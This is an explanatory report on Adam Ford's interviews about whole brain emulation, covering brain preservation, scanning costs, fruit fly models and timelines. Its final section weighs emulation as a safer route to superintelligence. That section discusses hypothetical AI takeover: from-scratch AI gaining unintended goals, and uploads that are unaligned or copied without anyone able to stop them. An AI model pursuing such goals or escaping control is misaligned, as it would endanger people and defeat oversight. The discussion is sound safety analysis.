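# Adam Ford's interviews on whole brain emulation and mind uploading

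## Who Adam Ford is and whom he interviewed about brain emulation

Adam Ford is an Australian futurist and interviewer. He runs Science, Technology and the Future, a website and YouTube channel he usually calls SciFuture, where he has published long conversations with scientists, philosophers and other futurists since the early 2010s. Several of them are about whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Its most discussed use is mind uploading, which means moving or copying a person's mind into a computer using such a model. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Ford's guests include some of the people who have worked longest on how it might be done.

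Ford works as a data architect, analyst and engineer and holds a master's degree in IT from RMIT, a university in Melbourne, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *How Superintelligent AI Will Likely Transform Our Future* (2022), the notice for a talk he gave. He is also an affiliate scholar of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that favours human enhancement. When he interviewed the head of a religious transhumanist group, Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Adam Ford of Humanity+ Interviews Lincoln Cannon on Transhumanism and Mormonism* introduced him as a director of Humanity+, an international organisation for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. Skepticon, an Australian sceptics' convention, adds that he convenes Future Day, an attempt to establish 1 March as a day for thinking about the future, and calls him a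 "grass roots journalist" at work on a documentary about AI.

Ford's interviews cover a wide range of subjects. His *Progressive vs Degenerative Research Programmes wrapper* (2023) announces an interview with the philosopher Leslie Allan on how research programmes advance or stagnate, and his older posts cover GPT-3, quantum logic and the abolition of suffering. A local meetup group, Science Technology and the Future, has 6,745 members. The 2022 notice quotes Ford as expecting progress in AI to be "explosive", and more significant than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He interviews as a sympathetic insider, which helps him get long answers from specialists but makes hostile questioning unlikely.

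### What whole brain emulation means

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator is a program that reproduces the workings of one kind of machine on another, so that software written for the first will run on the second. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, one of Ford's guests, compared brain emulation to "emulating a Macintosh on a PC" in a *Popular Science* article excerpted in McGill University's *Uploading humanity to a computer*. The comparison understates the difficulty, because engineers can look up how a Macintosh works but would have to work out most of a brain's specification from the tissue.

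That work would begin with recording the brain's structure. In the usual proposal, technicians fix a brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and image the slices with electron microscopes. If scanners are not yet good enough, technicians could preserve the brain and leave the scanning to a later generation, which is why preservation comes up so often in Ford's interviews.

In the next step, reconstruction, software traces each neuron from image to image and assembles the connectome, a map of all the neurons in the brain and the connections between them. To simulate the brain, modellers also need to know how strongly each connection acts and how each cell responds to signals, which they would have to infer from the shape and chemistry of the tissue. A computer could then run the model, calculating from moment to moment how every neuron responds to the others and to signals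 from a body or a virtual environment. If the record and the reconstruction captured enough detail, the model should remember what the original person remembered and react as that person would have. Scientists don't yet know how much detail is enough.

Uploading by this sequence is called scan-and-copy, and it usually destroys the original brain. Brain Inspired's *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth* (2021), the notes to a podcast in which two of Ford's guests appeared without him, treats it as one of two basic approaches. The main alternative in Ford's interviews is gradual replacement, in which surgeons or very small machines would swap parts of a living brain for artificial ones until none of the original was left.

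An emulation models one individual's brain, while a simulation, in the narrow sense, draws on statistics about brains in general, such as typical numbers of cells and the average odds that one type connects to another. A simulation might therefore behave like a brain without behaving like any particular person's. Writers in the field do not keep to this distinction. *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical roadmap that much later discussion starts from, defines emulation in its abstract as the "hypothetical future simulation of the human brain". A speaker's choice of word therefore doesn't reliably show which kind of model they mean, which depends on whether the model is based on one individual's data.

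De novo AI, the kind behind today's language models, is further still from brain emulation. Its designers train it on text, images and other data without copying a brain. Neuromorphic AI falls between emulation and de novo AI because it borrows principles from the brain but doesn't reproduce a particular one. Keith Wiley, another of Ford's guests, has built small examples. On his website, he describes a 2020 project that sorted pictures of butterflies using neuromorphic chips with a total of 16,128 artificial neurons. The chips' neuron-like design comes from biology, but they could not hold any animal's memories.

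### The guests and their stake in the subject

Sandberg and Bostrom gave several reasons to care about emulation. It would be a testing ground for neuroscience, brains that could be copied would have a large economic impact, and individuals might gain backup copies and a kind of digital immortality. Ford's guests can be roughly grouped by these reasons, and nearly all of them had spent much of their careers on the idea before he filmed them.

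Koene is the organiser among them, and began bringing emulation researchers together in 1994. *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group in California, introduced him as founder and chief executive of Carboncopies, a non-profit foundation that promotes emulation research. He was then also science director of the 2045 Initiative, which had similar aims.

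Kenneth Hayworth is president and co-founder of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered prizes for keeping a brain's fine structure intact. The foundation's *Kenneth Hayworth* also describes his work at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, where he has tried to extend a method of electron microscopy to much larger pieces of brain. He has an unusually direct stake because he put forward the prize, witnessed the winning procedure and imaged the winning samples himself.

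Wiley is a computer scientist with a doctorate from the University of New Mexico. The podcast The World Transformed introduced him as an original member of the Mind Uploading Research Group, an online community of the mid-1990s, and as author of *A Taxonomy and Metaphysics of Mind Uploading*. His main interest is whether an uploaded person would still be the same person. By 2018 he was communications director at Koene's foundation, according to Carboncopies' *Mapping Connectomes with Ion Beam SEM* (2018).

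Anders Sandberg wrote the 2008 roadmap with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The University of Oxford's *Dr Anders Sandberg* lists the roadmap alongside his publications on global catastrophic risk, human enhancement and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, so emulation is one of his many interests.

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and, according to Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, also held a position at the Future of Humanity Institute. He told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that his book *The Age of Em* was a serious attempt to work out what would happen once brain emulations existed. He expected the disruption to be on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger.

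These people know one another's work well. Koene and Wiley supplied questions for Ford to ask Hayworth. Koene wrote an endorsement for Wiley's novel, Wiley wrote for the Brain Preservation Foundation's blog, and Hayworth spoke at a Carboncopies workshop that Wiley summarised. Agreement between two of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers. They do disagree, sometimes sharply, but mostly about means and timing. The recordings below include no neuroscientist who thinks the whole project is misconceived.

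### The recordings

Hanson's interview is the hardest to date because the year is unconfirmed. His short blog post *Adam Ford Interview*, on Overcoming Bias, says Ford filmed him outside Christ Church in Oxford "last December". By then Ford had 506 videos on YouTube, nearly all of them with futurists. He cut the conversation to 31 minutes and eleven topics, an average of under three minutes each. Emulation came fourth, between utopia and dystopia. The other topics were morality tales about the future, near and far modes of thinking (Hanson's terms for how people reason about close and distant things), escapism and mythology, progress and nature, change and acceleration, growth and its risks, and the road ahead. Ford interviewed Hanson several more times, but George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists the interviews from 2014, 2018, 2020 and 2021 under aliens and the Great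 Filter, a proposed explanation for why the universe looks empty.

The Hayworth interview can be dated more firmly, because *Ken Hayworth* announced it on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies on 26 February 2016. Researchers at 21st Century Medicine had just won the foundation's prize for preserving the brain of a small mammal. Their method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, fixes a brain with a lethal chemical, then cools it to an ice-free solid for long storage. Ford welcomed Hayworth "back on the show", so the two had spoken at least once before.

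Wiley is the most frequent guest of the group and lists six interviews with Ford. Three are from July and August 2024, when he was promoting *Contemplating Oblivion*, a novel set a million years from now among people who have computerised their brains. Ford introduced one of these on his blog in *Keith Wiley*. Koene joined Wiley for another, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Whole Brain Emulation & Mind Uploading with Keith Wiley & Randal Koene* includes it with Ford's apology for a sound problem. The third may be the undated talk in Ford's *Keith Wiley — Mind Uploading & Whole Brain Emulation*, since the title fits Wiley's summary of the set, but the talk could be earlier.

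The latest recording, Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg* (2026), pairs Sandberg with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who had already talked to Ford about GPT-3 in 2020. It went up on 11 March 2026 and lasts about two hours. None of its 38 timestamped headings mentions emulation or uploading, but it opens with functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what its parts do, whatever they are made of. Most hopes for uploading depend on something like that view.

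Ford's channel also has a lecture on emulation that James Fodor gave at a Future Day event. Lifeboat Foundation's *Future Day — James Fodor — Whole Brain Emulation* (2025) is a repost, and the lecture may be much older. Fodor drew most of his material from the 2008 roadmap.

| Date | Guest | Occasion and topic | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A December, year unconfirmed | Robin Hanson | Filmed in Oxford; emulation one of eleven topics | List of topics |
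| 26 February 2016 (announcement) | Kenneth Hayworth | The small mammal brain preservation prize | Transcript with gaps |
| September 2016 | Keith Wiley | His video *Voyages of the Ship of Theseus*, on identity | One line in Wiley's list |
| January 2018 | Keith Wiley | A coming Carboncopies workshop on reverse engineering the brain | One line in Wiley's list |
| March 2018 | Keith Wiley | The award of the large mammal brain preservation prize | One line in Wiley's list |
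| July–August 2024 | Keith Wiley | His novel *Contemplating Oblivion* | Description |
| July–August 2024 | Randal Koene and Keith Wiley | Emulation, uploading, neuroprosthetics, Carboncopies and the novel | Description |
| Undated, perhaps 2024 | Keith Wiley | Gradual replacement against scan-and-copy | Description |
| 1 March 2025 (repost) | James Fodor | Future Day lecture on emulation | Synopsis |
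| 11 March 2026 (posting) | Anders Sandberg and Joscha Bach | Consciousness, AI and ethics | Timestamped headings |

Ford may well have had separate conversations with Koene, or with Sandberg alone. Carboncopies' *Interviews* lists several of Koene's appearances under titles such as "Substrate Independent Minds", but it gives no dates and doesn't mention Ford, so none of them can go into the table with confidence.

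### How much the written record can support

Only the Hayworth interview comes with a transcript, *Verifiable brain preservation* (Ford and Hayworth). It is long and detailed enough to follow an argument from question to answer, but it is rough. The text breaks off and resumes mid-sentence, with time markers at 44 minutes and 1 hour 18 minutes, and at one point the connection between the two men failed. The transcriber wrote "Keith Reily" for Keith Wiley and "Michael Schumer" for the sceptic Michael Shermer, and may have misheard other things too, so the overall line of Hayworth's reasoning is safer to rely on than any single figure or phrase.

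The transcript is also the best evidence of how Ford works. He sets out the programme at the start, asks short questions and lets the guest talk, often for several minutes. Some of his questions are ones an outsider would ask, such as why anybody would want to preserve their brain when, as he put it, that "sounds gruesome". Others are technical, such as whether the procedure had saved anything beyond the connectome.

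The other recordings come with much less written material, and it can mislead. Ford's description of the undated Wiley talk is mostly a passage from one of Wiley's papers, which argues that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent for personal identity. The passage is good evidence of what Wiley had published and a fair guess at what he told Ford, but only the video contains his actual answers and any objections Ford raised. Many of the headings for Sandberg and Bach are whole assertions, for example that minds are processes and not states, but they don't show which of the two men made the assertion or whether the other accepted it. Hanson's list shows only that he and Ford discussed emulation in Oxford, so his opinions on the subject have to come from his books and from interviews he gave to other people.

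## How a brain would be preserved, scanned and run, and how soon

### Preserving the tissue

Hayworth described the first stage, preservation, to Ford in 2016, just after the small mammal prize was awarded. Brain tissue starts to break down soon after its blood supply stops, so a preservation method has to halt the decay quickly and then keep the tissue stable for decades or centuries. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation uses a different chemical for each job, and technicians pump both through the brain's blood vessels.

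The first chemical is glutaraldehyde, a fixative that Hayworth likened to embalming fluid. It bonds proteins to one another and locks them in place almost at once, which stops decay but is also lethal. Over the next four hours, at room temperature, technicians add a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, until it reaches 65% weight per volume and has replaced much of the water. They can then store the brain at −135 °C, where it turns solid without forming ice. Hayworth expects a brain in this state to last thousands of years, and thinks that even a few weeks of accidental warming would do it little harm (Ford and Hayworth).

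The fixative has to go in before the cryoprotectant. 21st Century Medicine had earlier entered a brain treated with cryoprotectant alone, which contained no ice but had shrunk so much that Hayworth couldn't tell whether its connections were intact. Shawn Mikula, at a Max Planck institute in Germany, produced the rival entry by soaking a mouse brain in chemicals and setting it in plastic. The chemicals penetrated unevenly and destroyed some large bundles of nerve fibres. Soaking also gets harder as brains get bigger. The winning method delivers its chemicals through the blood vessels, which reach every part of a brain of any size, and Hayworth told Ford that it could work on a whale.

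Hayworth's checks were strict. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, an account by the method's inventor, describes three long days working on a rabbit and a pig, with tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever Hayworth was not watching them. He imaged the tissue at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres, fine enough to follow connections about 100 nanometres wide. Nobody can image a whole mammal brain at that resolution, so he took random samples from different regions. He and a second judge, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images. Hayworth told Ford in 2016 that the pig brain needed only the same imaging to win the large mammal prize. It won in 2018, and the Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* put the award at $80,000.

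Ford asked whether anything beyond the connectome had survived. Hayworth said he had tested only the connectome. He expected most of the chemistry at the synapses, the junctions between neurons, to survive too, because researchers routinely identify proteins in tissue fixed with glutaraldehyde. He wanted a dedicated study to confirm this, but money was short.

### The 99% estimate

Cryonics is the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Hayworth said its supporters usually give their own methods a 1 to 10% chance of preserving a brain well enough, while he gave aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation 99%. His estimate covers only whether the preserved brain would contain enough to make revival possible, not whether anyone would ever attempt it. He reasoned that the standard theories of memory and the main fallback theories all place memories in structures that the method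 preserves, so it would fail only if neuroscience were badly wrong about memory.

That is a good reason for confidence, but it doesn't give a number. The images showed that neurons could be traced in the samples, but the idea that memories could be recovered from that wiring rests on theory. Hayworth also told Ford that he didn't know whether certain proteins at the synapses keep their shape, and that the method loses the fluid-filled space between cells. The inventor's company, Nectome, takes a similar position in *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough*: its staff disagree about how much structure is enough but agree that they preserve more than they expect anyone to need.

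The estimate also assumes good conditions. In the prize experiments, the animal's heart was still beating when the surgeons began. Hayworth told Ford that the results provided no evidence about a diseased brain that had gone without blood for several minutes, which is the usual state of a brain after a natural death.

### Preserving people

Ford relayed Koene's question about whether people who want uploading should wait for the new method or sign up in the meantime with Alcor, a cryonics organisation that Hayworth had left for lack of evidence. Hayworth said that he would refuse even a competent early version if he were dying. He compared himself to a researcher whose promising cancer drug has worked only in mice. If outsiders took the formula and sold it to patients, a botched case could discredit the research and lead to far more deaths than the early sales had prevented. He thought cryonics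 had already been discredited this way, because early companies froze people badly and cryobiologists then disowned the whole idea. He admitted that this reading of history was only his opinion, but his advice depends on it. If early use would not delay acceptance by mainstream medicine, the case for letting people die untreated is weak.

He hoped that hospitals would offer the procedure within five or ten years. Ten years later, a startup is becoming the first to offer it. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reported in May that the company was preparing to preserve the brains of terminally ill people.

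Preserving a person is harder than preserving an animal because surgeons can't legally pump fixative into a living person, even one who is dying and consents. They have to wait until a doctor declares death. Nectome found in experiments on rats that surgeons then have about 12 minutes, provided the patient has already received a blood thinner. The abstract of the company's pig study, which Lifeboat Foundation reposted, puts the limit at roughly 14 minutes after the heart stops. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* reports that Nectome's team finished the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes and got tissue that looked traceable.

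Andrew Critch, co-founder of a philanthropic fund, tested the company's claims on a rat. He watched the team wait five minutes after the rat's heart stopped before they began. They kept one half of the brain at −32 °C overnight and the other in an oven at 60 °C. Critch then picked slices at random for a laboratory in Berkeley to image. After consulting neuroscientists, he judged both halves traceable and recommended investing $550,000.

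Results in people are much worse. The best-preserved whole human brain that the inventor knew of came from a man who had died 90 minutes before the procedure began. Some regions received no fixative, and Hayworth judged that even the better ones were not traceable. In *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, pathologists removed a woman's brain 20 hours after her assisted death and soaked it in fixative. They could still make out synapses, but the tissue was full of holes. Nectome plans to begin within minutes of an assisted death, which should avoid most of this damage, but its evidence that this will work comes from pigs and rats.

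### Scanning

Scanning destroys the preserved brain, because microscopes can show synapses only in very thin or specially treated tissue. The images are made of voxels, which are three-dimensional pixels. If each voxel is 10 nanometres on a side and takes up one byte, a cubic millimetre contains 100,000³ voxels and takes up 10¹⁵ bytes. A human brain, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would then take up about 1.2 × 10²¹ bytes.

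| Tissue | Volume | Image data | Time on one fast electron microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample | 1 mm³ | 10¹⁵ bytes | About two months |
| Mouse brain | 500 mm³ | 5 × 10¹⁷ bytes | 80 years |
| Human brain | 1.2 million mm³ | 1.2 × 10²¹ bytes | 190,000 years |

The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the times for whole brains, and the time for the small sample follows from them. The essay estimates that scanning one human brain this way would cost around $100 billion. Most of the data would be temporary, since the wiring diagram would take up only a few petabytes, a few millionths of the total.

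A newer method, expansion microscopy, may be much cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to around 20 times its length, width and height, which makes synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. The essay estimates that scanning a human brain this way would take 16,000 machine-years and cost about $4 billion, assuming faster optics that nobody has yet combined with the best version of the method. Researchers can also label particular proteins in colour, whereas electron microscopes produce only greyscale images.

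Tracing the neurons has so far cost more than imaging them. The tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two together, and people have to find the mistakes. This takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026). In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that correcting a whole mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released a tracing program, PATHFINDER, that cuts the human work by a factor of about 80, and Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A human connectome is still far off. Correction alone costs around $1,000 per rodent neuron, and the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent to map a human brain for $1 billion.

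### Running the model

Sandberg and Bostrom define formally what the computer would have to reproduce. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t and I the signals reaching it. Its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output, such as speech or movement, is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own rules, F and G, is an emulation only if F matches f, so that its internal states follow one another as the brain's do. Producing the right output by some other route is not enough. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so small differences will grow, and a good emulation only has to stay within the range of things the original might have done.

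They also hypothesize that nobody needs to understand how a brain thinks to emulate it. Programmers would need a full record of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Neuroscientists don't yet know how fine those parts have to be. An emulator of an old computer can ignore the voltages inside the chip when it reproduces a sum, but may have to model the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect, and a brain could be more like either case.

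The level of detail largely determines how much computing power an emulation needs. A model that divides each neuron into many compartments can take about 100 times as much computation as one that treats the neuron as a single point. Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with the simplest neuron models would need 20,000 graphics processors, about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The 2026 essay assumes more detailed neurons but skips computation for inactive synapses, and estimates 10,000 to 40,000 processors. Getting similar figures from such different assumptions suggests that both are rough. Either number of processors would fit in a large data centre, where the main difficulty would be moving data between them fast enough.

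In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. They used 14,000 processors to simulate about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed. They had guessed most of the model's wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, so its size is little indication of how close anyone is to emulating a person.

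### Why the wiring may not be enough

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but a scan may still leave open what they do. Receptor proteins help determine how strongly a synapse acts, but different ones look the same under an electron microscope. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) points out that many combinations of settings can also fit the same wiring. Modellers need recordings of living neurons to choose among them.

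Learning is the hardest part to emulate. Synapses change strength over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days, through molecular machinery that researchers understand poorly. They can't watch these changes at full resolution because scanning a brain in that much detail destroys it. Most current models therefore keep every connection at a fixed strength. A human emulation built this way might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not form a lasting memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that if programmers added the wrong rules for learning, the result might resemble someone on long-term medication, recognisable but with altered moods and habits of learning.

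Koene's approach differs most from Hayworth's on this point. Hayworth would preserve the brain first and leave later generations to read it. Koene wants researchers to measure living brains in steps, so they can check a model of each small part against the activity of the original. Ford's 2024 talk with him and Wiley covered neuroprosthetics, devices that replace or assist parts of the nervous system, according to the description that Lifeboat Foundation reposted. A prosthesis is a natural test of Koene's approach because it has to work with the living tissue around it.

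Koene's route would let researchers discover mistakes early, but it is limited by current recording technology. No method has yet recorded single electrical pulses from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover half of them, and only when the worm is held still. The largest recordings, in mice, measure each of a million cells about 20 times a second. Schons calculates that recording a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion measurements a second, nearly a million times as many.

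The two approaches may depend on each other. If neurons respond and learn by much the same rules in everyone, researchers could work out those rules in small animals and laboratory-grown human cells, then apply them to a scan of one person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend something similar, with complete recordings, wiring and chemistry collected from the same individual worms, fish and flies before anyone attempts a mammal. Hayworth's plan depends on that work succeeding, because even a perfectly preserved brain couldn't be uploaded without the rules to run it.

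### What the fruit fly models can do

The fruit fly is the best test so far of how much wiring alone can explain. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model of an adult fly's brain from its connectome, which has about 140,000 neurons. When they activated the model's taste neurons with simulated sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in patterns reasonably close to recordings from real flies. The model's neurons were very simple, so much of this match came from the wiring. But the researchers had silenced most of the brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not learn.

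In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body, and its chief executive appeared to claim on social media that it had uploaded a fly. The video shows an insect walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes more modest claims. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes signals from the body to the brain model and back, but it uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain. The team chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, generate the walking movements.

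Koene's Carboncopies Foundation objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body that can already walk can make almost any signal look like behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. The foundation wants researchers to compare the activity inside the model with that of a living fly, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Eon had already conceded most of the technical points, and in its own account it warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure is sufficient. The remaining dispute is mainly over the word "upload", where the foundation has the better case because nobody has shown that the model carries the memories of any individual fly.

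Better maps should make the next test harder to pass by accident. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers the brain and nerve cord of one male fly, and the cord contains much of the movement circuitry that Eon's controllers replaced. Another map, published in June 2026, traces how the fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, this map challenges the idea that behaviour is controlled centrally. If that idea is wrong, emulating the brain alone would leave out part of what produces an animal's behaviour.

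No one has mapped a whole mouse brain. A programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028. Researchers have recorded the activity of some 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then scanned the same brain, which gives modellers the paired data they most need.

### How soon

Fodor expected working models of an entire human brain "within a few decades", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of the synopsis for his Future Day lecture on Ford's channel. He based this partly on Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Computing power has since become one of the smaller obstacles, so that part of his argument matters less now. His date has held up better, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of a few decades. Hayworth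 was more cautious, suggesting to Ford that it might take 100 years to develop a way to revive a preserved person.

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast. He expects an accurate model of a fly or larval fish brain in three to eight years, for around $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse model could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the mouse model could take ten years longer and the human model 20 to 50 years longer. Much of the uncertainty is about funding and staffing, since fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

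Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as it has in other fields, because so much of the work is slow chemistry on real tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly argues that even if AI did all the design and analysis, researchers would still have to grow neurons, test the process on mice and scan a human brain, which would probably take about a year or more.

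Schons's dates are also for the first human brain models, which he expects to combine data from many brains and so to have no particular person's memories or personality. He considers uploading an individual mind a further, more speculative step and gives no date for it.

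## Whether emulation would be a safer route to superintelligence

Superintelligence means an intelligence far above the best humans in nearly every field. A common worry is that AI built from scratch could reach that level with goals nobody intended. Some researchers have therefore proposed reaching superintelligence through emulation, so that the first minds to surpass ours would begin as copies of people. The proposal works only if emulation is safer than the alternatives and researchers can finish it first.

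### What Ford's guests told him

Ford's guests left very little in writing on this question. Like Hayworth's interview, Ford's interview with Koene in a Melbourne park on 16 August 2012 has a transcript. In Ford's *SIM, Emulation, Structure & Function*, Koene does not discuss safety. He says researchers have to copy the brain's low-level machinery because they know a good deal about neurons and synapses but too little about higher mental functions to build a mind from the top down.

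Two of his other answers bear on safety. He counted neuromorphic hardware, including a chip project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as progress towards emulation. He also expected better knowledge of the brain to lead to more efficient and more capable versions of mental functions. Critics of emulation research worry about this overlap between emulating brains and improving on their functions, because the improved versions need not be copies of any person.

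Ford's footage may contain more on this question. He filmed all of that month's Singularity Summit Australia, where Koene sat on two panels with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. However, *Singularity Summit Australia 2012*, a page about Koene's visit, mentions a transcript of only one video. Neither Hanson's topic list on Overcoming Bias nor the Lifeboat Foundation headings for Sandberg and Bach mention emulation as a safer route. The case for it has to come from what these guests and others said elsewhere.

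### Why an emulation might be safer

Anna Salamon set out the basic case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for MIRI that drew on joint work with Carl Shulman. She starts from the idea that an intelligent agent rearranges the world to suit its goals, and that a smarter one can rearrange more of it. She argues that most very large changes would kill us and that human values are a tiny part of the range of possible values, so designing a powerful AI that would leave us alone would take great precision.

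An emulation would avoid much of that design problem by starting with the values of the person it copied. Hanson said in his Scientific American interview that programmers can write a program's desires into it directly, while emulations inherit theirs. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that nobody would have to define fairness or happiness precisely enough for a machine to use. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying errors might do little harm. Psychiatrists also have long experience of recognising when a human mind has gone wrong. An early emulation would probably be no cleverer than a person, and Eth points out that none of the billions of people with human-level intelligence has taken over the world.

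The makers could also choose whom to copy. Eth expects a public debate about the first candidates, which should favour people who are clever and unusually ethical. But human values are not reliably good, a point Salamon made while showing a picture of marching soldiers. *3. Uploading*, an online essay on AI and ethics, objects that uploads would not be aligned with humanity, or even with one another, because humans aren't. Knowing someone for a long time gives good evidence of how they behave among equals, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave with a thousand copies of themselves and nobody able to stop them. The first volunteers may be unusual in other ways too, since the scan would probably kill them.

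The third advantage is speed. Suppose, for illustration, that running one emulation in real time takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, a tenth of Schons's estimate. A machine capable of 10²¹ operations a second could then run a thousand people in real time or, in principle, one person a thousand times as fast. In general, the number of people multiplied by their speed-up equals the machine's speed divided by the speed needed to run one person in real time.

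Salamon applied this to an arms race. By her account, the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If a team with the same lead could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, the researchers would experience 4,000 years in which to work on safety before the rival caught up. They would also speed up whenever computers did, so the AI programs they were testing would not seem to get faster to them. Their supervisors could repeatedly restart a saved copy and give it the same test, which they could not do with a living researcher.

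The 4,000 years is a best case. To run one mind a thousand times as fast, processors would have to exchange signals a thousand times as fast, and moving data is already expected to be the main difficulty at normal speed. Running a thousand people at normal speed is easier, but each would live through only four years, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Faster thinking also wouldn't make laboratory experiments finish sooner.

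The emulated researchers would also have to be able to learn. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online dialogue with Sandberg among the participants, discusses a plan to upload people so that they could do AI safety research at high speed. It left open, among other questions, whether the first uploads might resemble H.M., a famous patient who could not form new memories. Such uploads would be of little use as researchers, however fast they ran, because they would forget their results.

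### Why earlier might be safer

Sandberg and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the risk from emulation probably depends on the order in which the necessary research gets done. Other things being equal, they think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

In the invented example, if researchers finished the method when the fastest machine could do 10¹⁸ operations a second, the world would gain one emulated person, and governments could adapt as the numbers grew. If they finished when machines had reached 10²¹, a thousand could appear at once. If computers doubled in speed every two years, these situations would be about 20 years apart. Today, hardware would still limit the number of emulated people somewhat. On Schons's estimate of 20,000 processors per person, the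 owner of a million processors could run 50 people.

This argument conflicts with Salamon's because her researchers need a lot of spare computing power, while Eckersley and Sandberg want emulation to arrive before much is available. On the slower machine, a four-year lead would yield four years of work by one person. An early emulation would be safer largely because it would be weaker, which would also make it less useful for making other AI safe.

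Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. A larger first group would presumably be harder for any one person to dominate. They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Koene's answers to Ford suggest that research might happen in roughly this order, since he expected researchers to map the brain's structure well before they could record its activity in similar detail.

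The safety of emulation also depends in large part on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their machines. If computing power is easy to steal, a thief could run emulations on other people's hardware, and the technology would be more likely to destabilise relations between countries. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend open research and open-source software, but only because they see some reason to think the computers can be made secure. Open research would also make it harder for one team to keep the long lead that Salamon's scenario needs.

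### Koene's case for taking part, and Hanson's economy

Koene's main argument is that emulation would let people keep up with machines. He made it to another podcast host in December 2011, not to Ford. He said that people who stand by while machines advance may end up unable to understand what their own creations are doing. Emulation would let human minds gain the same abilities, and the change would feel gradual to those taking part. He worried about an arms race and admitted that someone could misuse the knowledge gained along the way. But he thought that doing nothing was not safe either, and that since somebody would develop these technologies, the people who worry about them should be involved.

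That is a case for human survival in a competitive world, which is a different aim from keeping superintelligence tied to present human values. In *Embracing competitive developments*, an abstract for a book chapter, Koene wants people to be able to adjust their minds' reward functions, which determine what a mind finds worth pursuing. He accepts that most changes to a human mind could endanger its survival, and proposes to make them gradually, using the full access that an emulation would provide. This is a reason for unease for anyone who wants emulation because it would preserve human values, since Koene regards the ability to change them as one of its benefits.

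Hanson expects competition to shape emulations as well, mainly through the labour market. He describes in *The Age of Em* training one emulation to do a job and then copying it a million times. Once the copies were cheap, perhaps within a century, they would replace humans in most jobs, and the world economy might double every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year.

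He thinks most of these workers would run at around a thousand times human speed. In Future Thinkers' *FTP030*, a podcast interview, he said that an emulation at that speed could talk to others up to about 40 kilometres away without noticing a delay. If it ran much faster, it would lose easy contact with most of its city. If a government took a week to respond to a problem, 19 years would pass for emulations running at a thousand times human speed.

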